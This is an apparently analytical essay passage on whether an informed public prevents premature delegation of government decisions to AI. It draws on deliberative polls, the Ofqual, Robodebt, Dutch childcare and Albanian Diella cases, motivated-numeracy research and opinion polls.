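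Few supporters changed their minds about the third proposal. Opposition grew by 18 points while support fell by only 2, so most of the new opponents had been undecided or had given no opinion. After learning more, most of these people concluded that the user should stay in control. The change on the fourth proposal was not statistically significant.

Someone can come to like AI more and also want to delegate less to it. A survey of general attitudes to AI would record only the first change.

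The lab's report gives no figures for how the control group's answers changed, so some of the shift among participants may have other causes. Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised the forum with the lab, although an advisory committee checked the briefing materials. Across this forum and Meta's two earlier ones, the share of people with a positive view of AI's impact on their own lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 points in Turkey.

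These gains can be smaller than the changes in a country's opinion over time. In the United States, 49.8% of participants had a positive view before the 2023 forum, but only 38.2% did before the 2025 forum. That fall of more than 11 points came over two years of ordinary life with chatbots, and a weekend's worth of learning regained 9 points. In Norway, support for AI in the public sector rose as people's knowledge grew, so wider familiarity does not move opinion in the same direction everywhere.

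The forum on glasses also tested knowledge instead of relying on self-ratings. The share who could pick out the right description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. Participants learned much less about how AI works. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. Tully and colleagues believe that knowing how AI works makes it seem less magical, but the forum taught too little about how it works to test their theory.

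Before the discussions, people with different levels of education gave significantly different ratings to only one proposal. Afterwards, they did so for seven, most of which concerned whether companies or governments should decide how people use the glasses. People whose schooling had ended with high school tended to be the most willing to let companies decide, and those who had not finished high school the least, with graduates in between, so support did not rise or fall steadily with education. Only about 14 participants had not finished high school, so this pattern may not be real. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is still unclear how much the effects of deliberation vary between demographic groups.

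Two other events suggest that deliberation helps people distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured them for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each action before it became final. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who discussed facial recognition technology became more opposed to it on average (a change of −0.34), however they had prepared. So deliberation does not always make people more favourable to a technology, although it did in Norway.

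In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a topic closer to the Norwegian one. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed how to regulate algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The lab compared them with 273 and 67 people, respectively, who did not take part, so the effect of the event can be separated from changes in national opinion.

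### Lessons and years of schooling

Most people will learn about AI from a course or a news story rather than a deliberative poll. Fewer than 1% of the Norwegians selected for the poll took part, and people who spend a day discussing public administration may be unusually willing to change their minds. A compulsory school lesson would also reach people with no interest in the subject.

The lesson that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian pupils did not significantly reduce how many of ChatGPT's wrong answers they accepted, and it led them to reject more of the right ones. But the researchers measured what pupils did with the answers, not what they thought of AI in government, and the two could move in opposite directions. A pupil might learn to distrust a chatbot's algebra but become more relaxed about tax offices after learning that they check forms with much simpler software.

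A single lesson is also a small part of an education. Governments sometimes create something close to an experiment with whole years of schooling when they raise the school-leaving age. Suppose a country raises it from 14 to 15 for everyone born from 1950 onwards. People born in 1949 and 1950 should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference between them in, say, trust in science probably comes from the extra schooling.

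A law that keeps pupils in school longer might add only 0.4 years of schooling on average, because most pupils would have stayed on anyway. If trust is 0.02 higher among people born in 1950, on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing 0.02 by 0.4 gives an effect of 0.05 per year of schooling. This estimate applies only to the people the law kept in school, but it largely avoids the confounding that weakens the surveys.

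Even a perfect study of this kind would provide little evidence about the effects of university, because a leaving-age law mostly affects pupils who would otherwise have left school early. It would also measure the effect of one extra year of school in the 1960s, on people who would now be in their mid-seventies.

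## Who challenged automated government decisions that went wrong

Surveys and experiments mostly cover government systems that participants have never dealt with. When a real system makes a mistake, deferring to it can mean paying a debt that isn't owed or accepting the wrong grade. Four cases show what people did instead: the algorithm that set English school grades in 2020, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister appointed as a "minister" in 2025. Governments may correct errors faster when the errors affect many articulate people on the same day than when they affect poor people one by one.

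### English school grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and a ranking of their pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's model used only the ranking:

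1. It took the grades that pupils at the same school had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted these for any difference between this year's pupils and earlier ones in their exam results at 16.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in order of rank.

If the adjusted record allowed a class of 20 one A and four Bs, the top pupil got the A and the next four got Bs, whatever their teacher had predicted. A gifted pupil at a school with a poor record could rank first and still miss the grade a university required.

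Ofqual used teachers' grades for the smallest classes because past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do. Those grades were generous, and private schools have more small classes. The proportion of grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

Specialists had raised doubts months earlier. In April the Royal Statistical Society offered two of its fellows as advisers, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society thought the agreement would stop them from commenting on the model for five years, and they did not take part. In July a House of Commons committee warned that the method might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. Ofqual published the method's full details only on results day, 13 August.

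On 13 August 2020, A-level pupils in England learned that a statistical model had lowered 39% of the grades their teachers had given. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education, lawyers working with them threatened to go to court, and MPs from the governing party passed on complaints from their constituents. On 17 August the government abandoned the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

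### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit fortnightly, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. From 2016 the government compared the earnings claimants had reported with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the claimant could not supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

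Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would average the income to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing, and then send a repayment demand to someone who had reported everything correctly. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, while the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

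Lawyers in the government's social services department advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law, according to a royal commission that reported in July 2023. Claimants began to complain publicly around Christmas 2016, and volunteers collected their stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept the scheme running. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other claimants never heard of the ruling. The scheme also continued after the national ombudsman investigated it that year. The commission later found that two departments had misled the ombudsman's office.

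No court considered the question until 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The department then recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid sued again for Deanna Amato, who had learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. The government conceded, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared that the debt had no valid basis. A few days earlier, the government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

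Australia's Robodebt scheme had run for more than three years by the time Deanna Amato's case against it ended, though the case took only about five months. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. That averages about A$4,000 each, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

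### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authorities check afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

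The software influenced whom officials checked, but most of the financial harm came from a rule that people applied. Parents who could not prove they had paid all of their own share of childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 might owe all of it because they could not prove a €200 payment. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them normal repayment plans.

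In an early case in 2014, the authorities stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authorities in 2017. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, along with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, forced the release of more facts. Parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Some who asked for their files received almost entirely blacked-out pages.

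Parents could go to court, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It changed its position in October 2019, about five years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament. The government resigned the next month.

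The role of nationality became clear only in July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authorities' use of it had been unlawful and discriminatory. The data protection authority can demand documents from other government bodies, but a parent with a letter demanding €12,000 had no way to discover how nationality had been used.

### Albania's virtual minister

Unlike in the other cases, nobody has yet shown that Albania's system, Diella, made a wrong decision, or any decision at all. It started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would oversee all public contracts. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", since software would be immune to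 bribes and intimidation.

European Western Balkans (2025) published an article that month arguing that the promise might be hopeful in a thriving democracy, but that Albania had no real opposition, its institutions were captured, and its media were under constant attack. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

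Thirty-nine members of parliament from Albania's opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister, Diella. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports their argument that it is dangerous to delegate public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

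On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. The court's announcement, which the Kosovan newspaper Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces, considers three powers under which the court might have reviewed the decrees:

- The court can review general rules, but the disputed wording had a legal effect only on the prime minister and created no new powers or bodies.
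- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and none had directly harmed them.
- It can examine whether someone may hold a constitutional office, but Diella does not hold one.

The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges described Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement, with no rights of its own and none of the features of a ministry. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

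The decrees therefore stand, nearly 13 months after the president issued them, but the title of minister has no legal force. The court also said that a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. A company that lost a tender could cite that statement if officials blamed the result on Diella, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

It is still unclear what Diella does in practice. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that nobody outside government knew whether it had been trained as an independent system. The government has given conflicting dates for its use in procurement. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed for autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (from the government's Media and Information Agency). But in a 7 October Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen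 nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, she promises a start "within autumn". Rama's remarks in November fit the later date better, since he says in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that the government is ready to begin building the new procurement system. Diella would oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, drawing on more than 40 public registers. Humans would still make the decisions, so the system would depend on officials to notice its mistakes.

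Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the case covers 19 of the agency's own procurement procedures, worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that insiders chose winners in advance and that companies that challenged tenders faced threats and violence until they withdrew their complaints. In August, IntelliNews reported that the agency's director and deputy director faced charges but that no one had been indicted. It also reported that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

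Rama points out that procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. But if the allegations are true, that figure cannot show whether tenders are honest, because an openly advertised tender counts as competitive even when someone has picked the winner beforehand. Losing bidders have the strongest reason to expose a bad decision by Diella, but they are the people the alleged scheme intimidated.

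Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, seems to be the only person who has sued over personal harm. According to NDTV's *The Woman Fighting To Reclaim Her Face From Albania's 'AI Minister'*, a court refused in February to suspend the use of her image, and her lawyer announced a claim for €1 million. Her complaint concerns her image, not any tender decision.

### Did it matter that people were hit on the same day?

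| Case | Who was affected | How they found out | Time until the government changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grades | Pupils, with 39% of teachers' A-level grades lowered | All on one morning | 4 days |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 benefit claimants | Separate letters over three years | More than 3 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents | Separate demands over several years | About 5 years to the court's change of position |
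| Diella | Nobody, as far as is known | Not applicable | No change, and no known error to correct |

The three cases with known errors fit the hypothesis, but the number of people affected cannot alone explain how quickly the errors were corrected. Robodebt affected more people than took A-levels in England that year.

Timing is a better explanation. In an English sixth form, nearly everyone got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends' results and their teachers' predictions. The Australian government sent 20,000 letters a week, about one for every 1,200 people. Someone who got a letter about earnings from several years before, and knew nobody else who had, could easily assume the mistake was their own.

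Being articulate or well educated does not seem to be enough unless many people are affected at the same time. Robodebt also pursued people who had claimed benefits as students. The British sub-postmasters who came under suspicion because of faulty accounting software ran small businesses and kept accounts for a living, but the Post Office accused them one at a time. Their prosecutions began around 2000, and the High Court did not confirm the software's faults until December 2019.

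Poor people can still benefit from a quick correction if an error also hits everyone else. Scotland used a similar grading method and published its results on 4 August 2020. The method had cut the pass rate in Highers, the main Scottish school-leaving exams, by about 15 percentage points among pupils from the most deprived areas and about 7 among those from the least deprived. The Scottish government reversed the downgrades a week later. Better-off families had also complained, so this does not show how quickly it would have acted if only the poorest had lost out.

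England had other advantages. The teachers' grades were already on file, so the government could replace the model's results almost overnight and at little direct cost. Universities were filling places that week, so a delay would have hurt everyone. Scotland had already backed down two days before the English results came out. The Australian government, by contrast, had counted on savings from Robodebt and had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars when it ended. The Dutch government had to reopen tens of thousands of cases.

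Access to a court made less difference than one might expect. In England the threat of a case added to the pressure, but the government gave way before any hearing. In Australia a court case ended the scheme, but only after someone managed to bring one that the department could not end by cancelling the debt. Dutch parents could go to court all along, but the judges agreed with the tax authorities. In Albania the court found that it had no power to review the decrees. A right to go to court helps only if the law favours the claimant or judges are willing to reconsider what it requires.

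With so few cases, and so many differences that favour England, nobody can say how much the pupils' numbers, their ability to make a case, the shared date and the easy remedy each contributed to England's reversal within four days. Comparing similar systems within one country would be more informative. If two benefits offices used the same faulty software, and one sent all its demands on one day while the other spread them over a year, the difference in complaints would show the effect of timing.

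The cases are also well known because somebody eventually exposed them. A formula that wrongly refuses a small grant to a few hundred people a year may never cause a scandal, so the known cases probably make correction look faster and more common than it is.

### An educated public and a few specialists

None of the four cases includes data on the education of the people involved, but they show what kinds of knowledge mattered. Pupils, claimants and parents could see that their own results were wrong, though working out why usually took someone with both specialist training and access to the documents.

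The English pupils needed specialists least. Without reading Ofqual's technical report, they could see that their schools' past results had counted against them, and the government gave way before any independent review of the model. Statisticians might have prevented the problem in April, but the terms of a confidentiality agreement kept them from getting access, and having more graduates among the parents would not have changed those terms.

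In Australia, a claimant could suspect that averaging was unfair, but Carney could explain why it was unlawful. A court challenge required a lawyer willing to take a case over a few thousand dollars and a claimant whose case the department would not settle before a ruling. In the Netherlands, González Pérez had clients, the journalists had sources, and members of parliament could question ministers. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authorities, concluded in a 2017 memo that the Eindhoven parents deserved compensation, but her superiors did not act on it, and it became public only in 2020.

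A few people with the right position and documents therefore did what many well-educated citizens could not have done by reading the news. Governments can also keep such people from being effective, whatever their education, by leaving tribunal decisions unpublished or blacking out files. Some of the Albanian agency's suspect tenders were state secrets. Unless the Albanian government publishes how Diella reaches its recommendations, an expert such as Semanaj will be able to judge them little better than any other voter.

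## The argument that informed citizens will prevent premature delegation

In England, Australia and the Netherlands, people challenged automated decisions only after the harm had begun. An informed public would do more good if it kept governments from handing over decisions too early. The argument that it will do this has four premises:

1. Informed people can tell premature delegation from justified delegation.
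2. They will oppose premature delegation.
3. There are enough of them, or they have enough influence, for politicians to take notice.
4. Their opposition changes what governments do.

The argument fails if any of the four is false. If each had an 80% chance of holding for a particular proposal, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

A rival argument reaches the opposite conclusion from three premises:

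- Educated people approve of leaving decisions to experts, and see algorithms in much the same light.
- They lose less than other people when an algorithm makes mistakes.
- They have enough influence to get their way.

The first argument is about informed people and the second is about educated people, and the two groups are not always the same. Both arguments could also be wrong if education makes little difference to which systems governments adopt.

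### A table that most people misread

If a government has tested a system, the evidence on whether it is ready will often be a small table of results. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, describe an experiment from 2013 on how well people read such tables. They showed some of their 1,111 American participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages:

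| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream (298 people) | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it (128 people) | 107 | 21 | 84% |

They then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. A smaller share of the people who used it got better, but someone who only compares 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, may conclude that the cream works.

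A ministry could present a trial of an AI just as misleadingly. If the AI decided 298 benefit claims and got 223 right, while officials decided 128 and got 107 right, the ministry could truthfully announce that the AI had made more than twice as many correct decisions, even though the officials were more accurate.

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was sometimes that the ban went with less crime and sometimes with more.

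Across all versions, 59% of people chose the wrong answer. Numeracy helped with the skin-cream table, but only among the highest scorers. Among the tenth or so of participants who got at least seven of nine questions right on a numeracy test, 75% read that table correctly. Only 57% of equally numerate people did so when the table was about handguns.

Numeracy helped partisans mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The researchers estimated how much likelier someone with a numeracy score of seven was to read the handgun table correctly than someone with the same politics and a score of three:

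| Politics | Right answer | Advantage of the more numerate person |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | The ban went with less crime | 32 points |
| Liberal Democrat | The ban went with more crime | 11 points |
| Conservative Republican | The ban went with more crime | 21 points |
| Conservative Republican | The ban went with less crime | 3 points |

The 11 and the 3 are too small to distinguish from zero. As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. People whose politics matched the right answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among people with a numeracy score of three and by 45 among those with a score of seven.

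Kahan and colleagues explain this by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One voter's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion that their side rejects can lose them friends. People accept a quick reading of the table if it gives the answer their side prefers, but look harder if it gives the other side's answer, and the numerate ones then find the mistake.

If AI in government became a party issue, numerate voters might use their skill to defend their own party's systems and attack the other's. This is a serious objection to the idea that informed people can recognise premature delegation. For the same reason, Kahan and colleagues doubt that science education or handing policy to insulated experts would end such disputes. But they also say that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty, and that on the rest, people with more skill tend to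 make better use of the evidence. By this account, numeracy should help people judge government AI as long as the parties do not divide over it.

The evidence was never very strong. The 20-point difference between the 45-point and 25-point gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. If a tenth of the participants scored seven or more, each of the four versions had only about 14 such people on each political side, although the statistical model also used everyone else's answers.

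### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Later researchers have mostly failed to find that numerate people are more biased. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that politics affected how people read the data, but not that it affected numerate people more. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post in reply, objecting that the study had tested 66 students rather than a cross-section of American adults. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, replicated the original finding with Australians and data on climate change.

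Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to settle the argument about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

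People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But more numerate people outperformed others by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, politics made less difference among more numerate people (2 points) than among less numerate people (19 points), though chance could explain that contrast (p = 0.089).

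Stagnaro and colleagues also list other teams' earlier attempts to replicate the original finding, of which one succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. In one of the six failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them.

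A narrower version of the original finding may hold. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 Americans and found extra bias among numerate people when they sorted participants by their prior views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their larger and more representative sample and found none.

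Most of this evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. People who are good with numbers read evidence on disputed policies better than others do, but like others, they tend to accept convenient results too easily. Many also misread difficult tables on subjects they have no feelings about.

How a government publishes its results may matter as much as voters' education. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) had participants read a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, first without help and then with it. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the political bias only slightly, whereas adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that people were 75% more accurate when the same numbers appeared on number lines. Requiring ministries to publish their AI systems' error rates as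 percentages, next to those of officials, might therefore improve public judgement more than extra maths lessons would.

Governments often publish no data on an automated system, but this weakens the argument less than it seems. A citizen who learns that no test results exist and that there is no way to appeal already knows enough to object that the delegation is premature. This objection requires no statistical knowledge, though the citizen does need to know that the system exists.

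### Public opinion on the pace and regulation of AI

Someone can recognise a bad plan and do nothing about it, or even welcome it because it saves money. Two recent American polls seem to suggest that people would object. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one taken after warnings about AI agents that escape their developers' control.

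| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC, October |
| It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% | AP-NORC, October |
| AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September |
| AI companies should slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac University, September |
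| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac University, September |
| They have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | Quinnipiac University, September |

Only 9% opposed independent safety standards, and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

The overall level of support for safety standards also limits how much graduates can differ from other people. About 35% of American adults have a bachelor's degree. Even if every American without a degree supported the standards, at least 60% of graduates would have to support them too for the total to reach 86%. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast could include all graduates or none. So a majority of graduates almost certainly want independent standards, but we can't tell from the totals whether they worry about the pace of AI more or less than other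 people.

None of these questions is about government departments using AI. People can want AI companies to meet safety standards and also want the tax office to use the systems that meet them, just as patients want regulators to test medicines so that they can take them with confidence. Strict regulation might even raise support for AI in government by assuring people that somebody has checked it. The question about human control comes closest to delegation, but a minister could satisfy most people by saying that an official signs every decision, even though officials often miss a machine's mistakes.

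Research on government use gives the second premise less support than the polls do. Graduates are slightly more favourable than others to AI in administration, and a day of learning in Norway made people more favourable. An advocate of the argument can reply that people can approve of AI without approving of premature delegation. The Norwegians may have concluded, correctly, that the three proposals were good. Informed people also seem to attach conditions. For example, the Americans who came to like AI more also turned against glasses that automatically choose what to record.

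The reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would describe the same system to all participants, telling half that auditors had checked it and that citizens could appeal its decisions, and the other half that neither was true. If the argument is right, the difference in approval should be larger among people who know more about AI and government. Wuttke and colleagues came close when they varied whether people could challenge an AI's decisions, but they did not estimate how reactions differed with education.

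Voters who would oppose a system if they studied it may sensibly decide not to study it, because reading a ministry's plans takes an evening and one voter's objection will almost never change them. Kahan and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why people don't trouble to get the facts right on gun control, and it applies equally to a consultation on benefits software. The argument is stronger for people whose work requires them to examine such plans, such as lawyers, journalists and members of parliamentary committees.

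### Who pays for the mistakes

According to the rival argument, educated people have less reason to look for mistakes because fewer mistakes affect them. Suppose software that polices benefit payments saves every adult €10 a year in tax, but each year wrongly demands €4,000 each from 2% of claimants. If 20% of people without degrees claim the benefit, they lose an average of €16 each through errors. If 5% of graduates claim it, they lose an average of €4. On average, the software leaves graduates €6 a year better off and everyone else €6 worse off.

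Both groups in this example could understand the system perfectly and still disagree about it. Even careful and compassionate graduates could disagree with the other group because they notice their own tax bill more than other people's letters. In the survey of Canada and 15 European countries, people on low incomes were less willing than others to accept the reasons for using algorithms, as self-interest would predict.

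But algorithms also make mistakes about people with degrees. Employers use them to sort applications for professional jobs, and tax offices use them to choose whom to audit. The English grading model hurt pupils who were about to go to university. Educated people therefore have a strong interest in the quality of some public systems. The rival argument is most convincing for systems that deal mainly with the poor, where that interest is weaker.

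The other part of the rival argument, that educated people approve of expert decisions, is weak as a general claim. Education has little or no link with support for government by experts, and König found no clear link between education and support for AI in political decisions. Graduates' extra support is mostly for AI in administration. This weakens the first argument, because administration is where the known damage has occurred. Robodebt matched income records, and the Dutch model chose which applications officials should examine. Before they went wrong, both would have sounded like the routine checking that graduates are most willing to hand over.

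### Whose opinions count

Few voters know much about AI in government. If 30 in every 100 voters are graduates, and one graduate in ten understands how the state uses AI, then these informed graduates make up three in every 100 voters, which is rarely enough to make a party change its plans. The argument therefore depends on informed people having more influence than their share of the vote gives them.

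Educated people participate more in politics. The Dutch political scientists Mark Bovens and Anchrit Wille argue in *Diploma Democracy* (2017) that graduates now govern Western Europe. People with low or medium qualifications make up about 70% of the electorate but are almost absent from parliaments and cabinets. Graduates also dominate political parties, interest groups and online consultations. The gap is smaller in voting than in activities that take more time or confidence, such as joining a party or contacting a politician. Graduates would therefore be overrepresented in a consultation on an AI system.

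Graduates can fill parliament without getting the policies they want. In *Degrees of Influence* (2021), Wouter Schakel and Daphne van der Pas compared what Dutch people with different levels of education wanted with what governments later did. Policy followed the preferences of highly educated people more closely than those of people with less schooling.

This evidence supports both arguments equally, because graduates' influence would help to stop premature delegation or to bring it about, depending on whether they opposed or supported it. On present evidence, they would use their influence mildly in favour of AI in routine administration, but nobody can say which side they would take if a government proposed to let AI make political decisions.

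But informed people may not need the backing of other graduates. The specialists in the Australian and Dutch cases owed their influence to their positions, so a country could increase this kind of influence without more graduates, for instance by funding more legal aid or giving auditors the right to inspect software.

### Whether governments respond

Even large majorities often fail to change policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), studied 1,779 proposed changes in American federal policy. Changes that about 80% of the public favoured took place only about 43% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the views of well-off people and interest groups, the preferences of the average citizen had almost no independent effect. Critics have replied that average and well-off Americans usually want the same things, so average citizens often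 get their way regardless. The study measured income, not education, though the two are correlated.

American policy on AI now fits the pessimistic reading. Most adults think that AI is developing too fast, but Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. Two thirds of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but few think that either party is better on the issue, so voters who want slower development have no obvious party to support. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans should help numerate people read the evidence fairly, but it may also make the issue less useful to politicians at elections.

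People who want to stop a new system have an advantage over people who want a new law, because many popular changes fail and it should be easier to block a change than to make one. But this helps only if the government needs parliament's approval, and a ministry can often start using software under its existing powers. Parliament and the public may then first hear of the software when it makes mistakes, after the ministry has dismissed staff and counted on the savings. Opponents then have to persuade the ministry to return to the old method, which is harder than blocking the software would have been.

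The English grades case supports this worry. Statisticians and a parliamentary committee raised doubts before results day, early enough to prevent the harm, but the government went ahead. It changed its decision only in response to later protests, mostly by people with no special knowledge of statistics, and by then the harm had been done.

The best reply is that successful prevention is hard to see. Ministers who expect statisticians and journalists to attack a system may drop it before announcing it, or add an appeals procedure to avoid a scandal. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction. It would leave no protest, court case or headline, so the famous failures could make an informed public look less effective than it is. Researchers could look for it by asking governments for records of automated systems they planned and then abandoned, and checking how often officials cited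 likely criticism as a reason.
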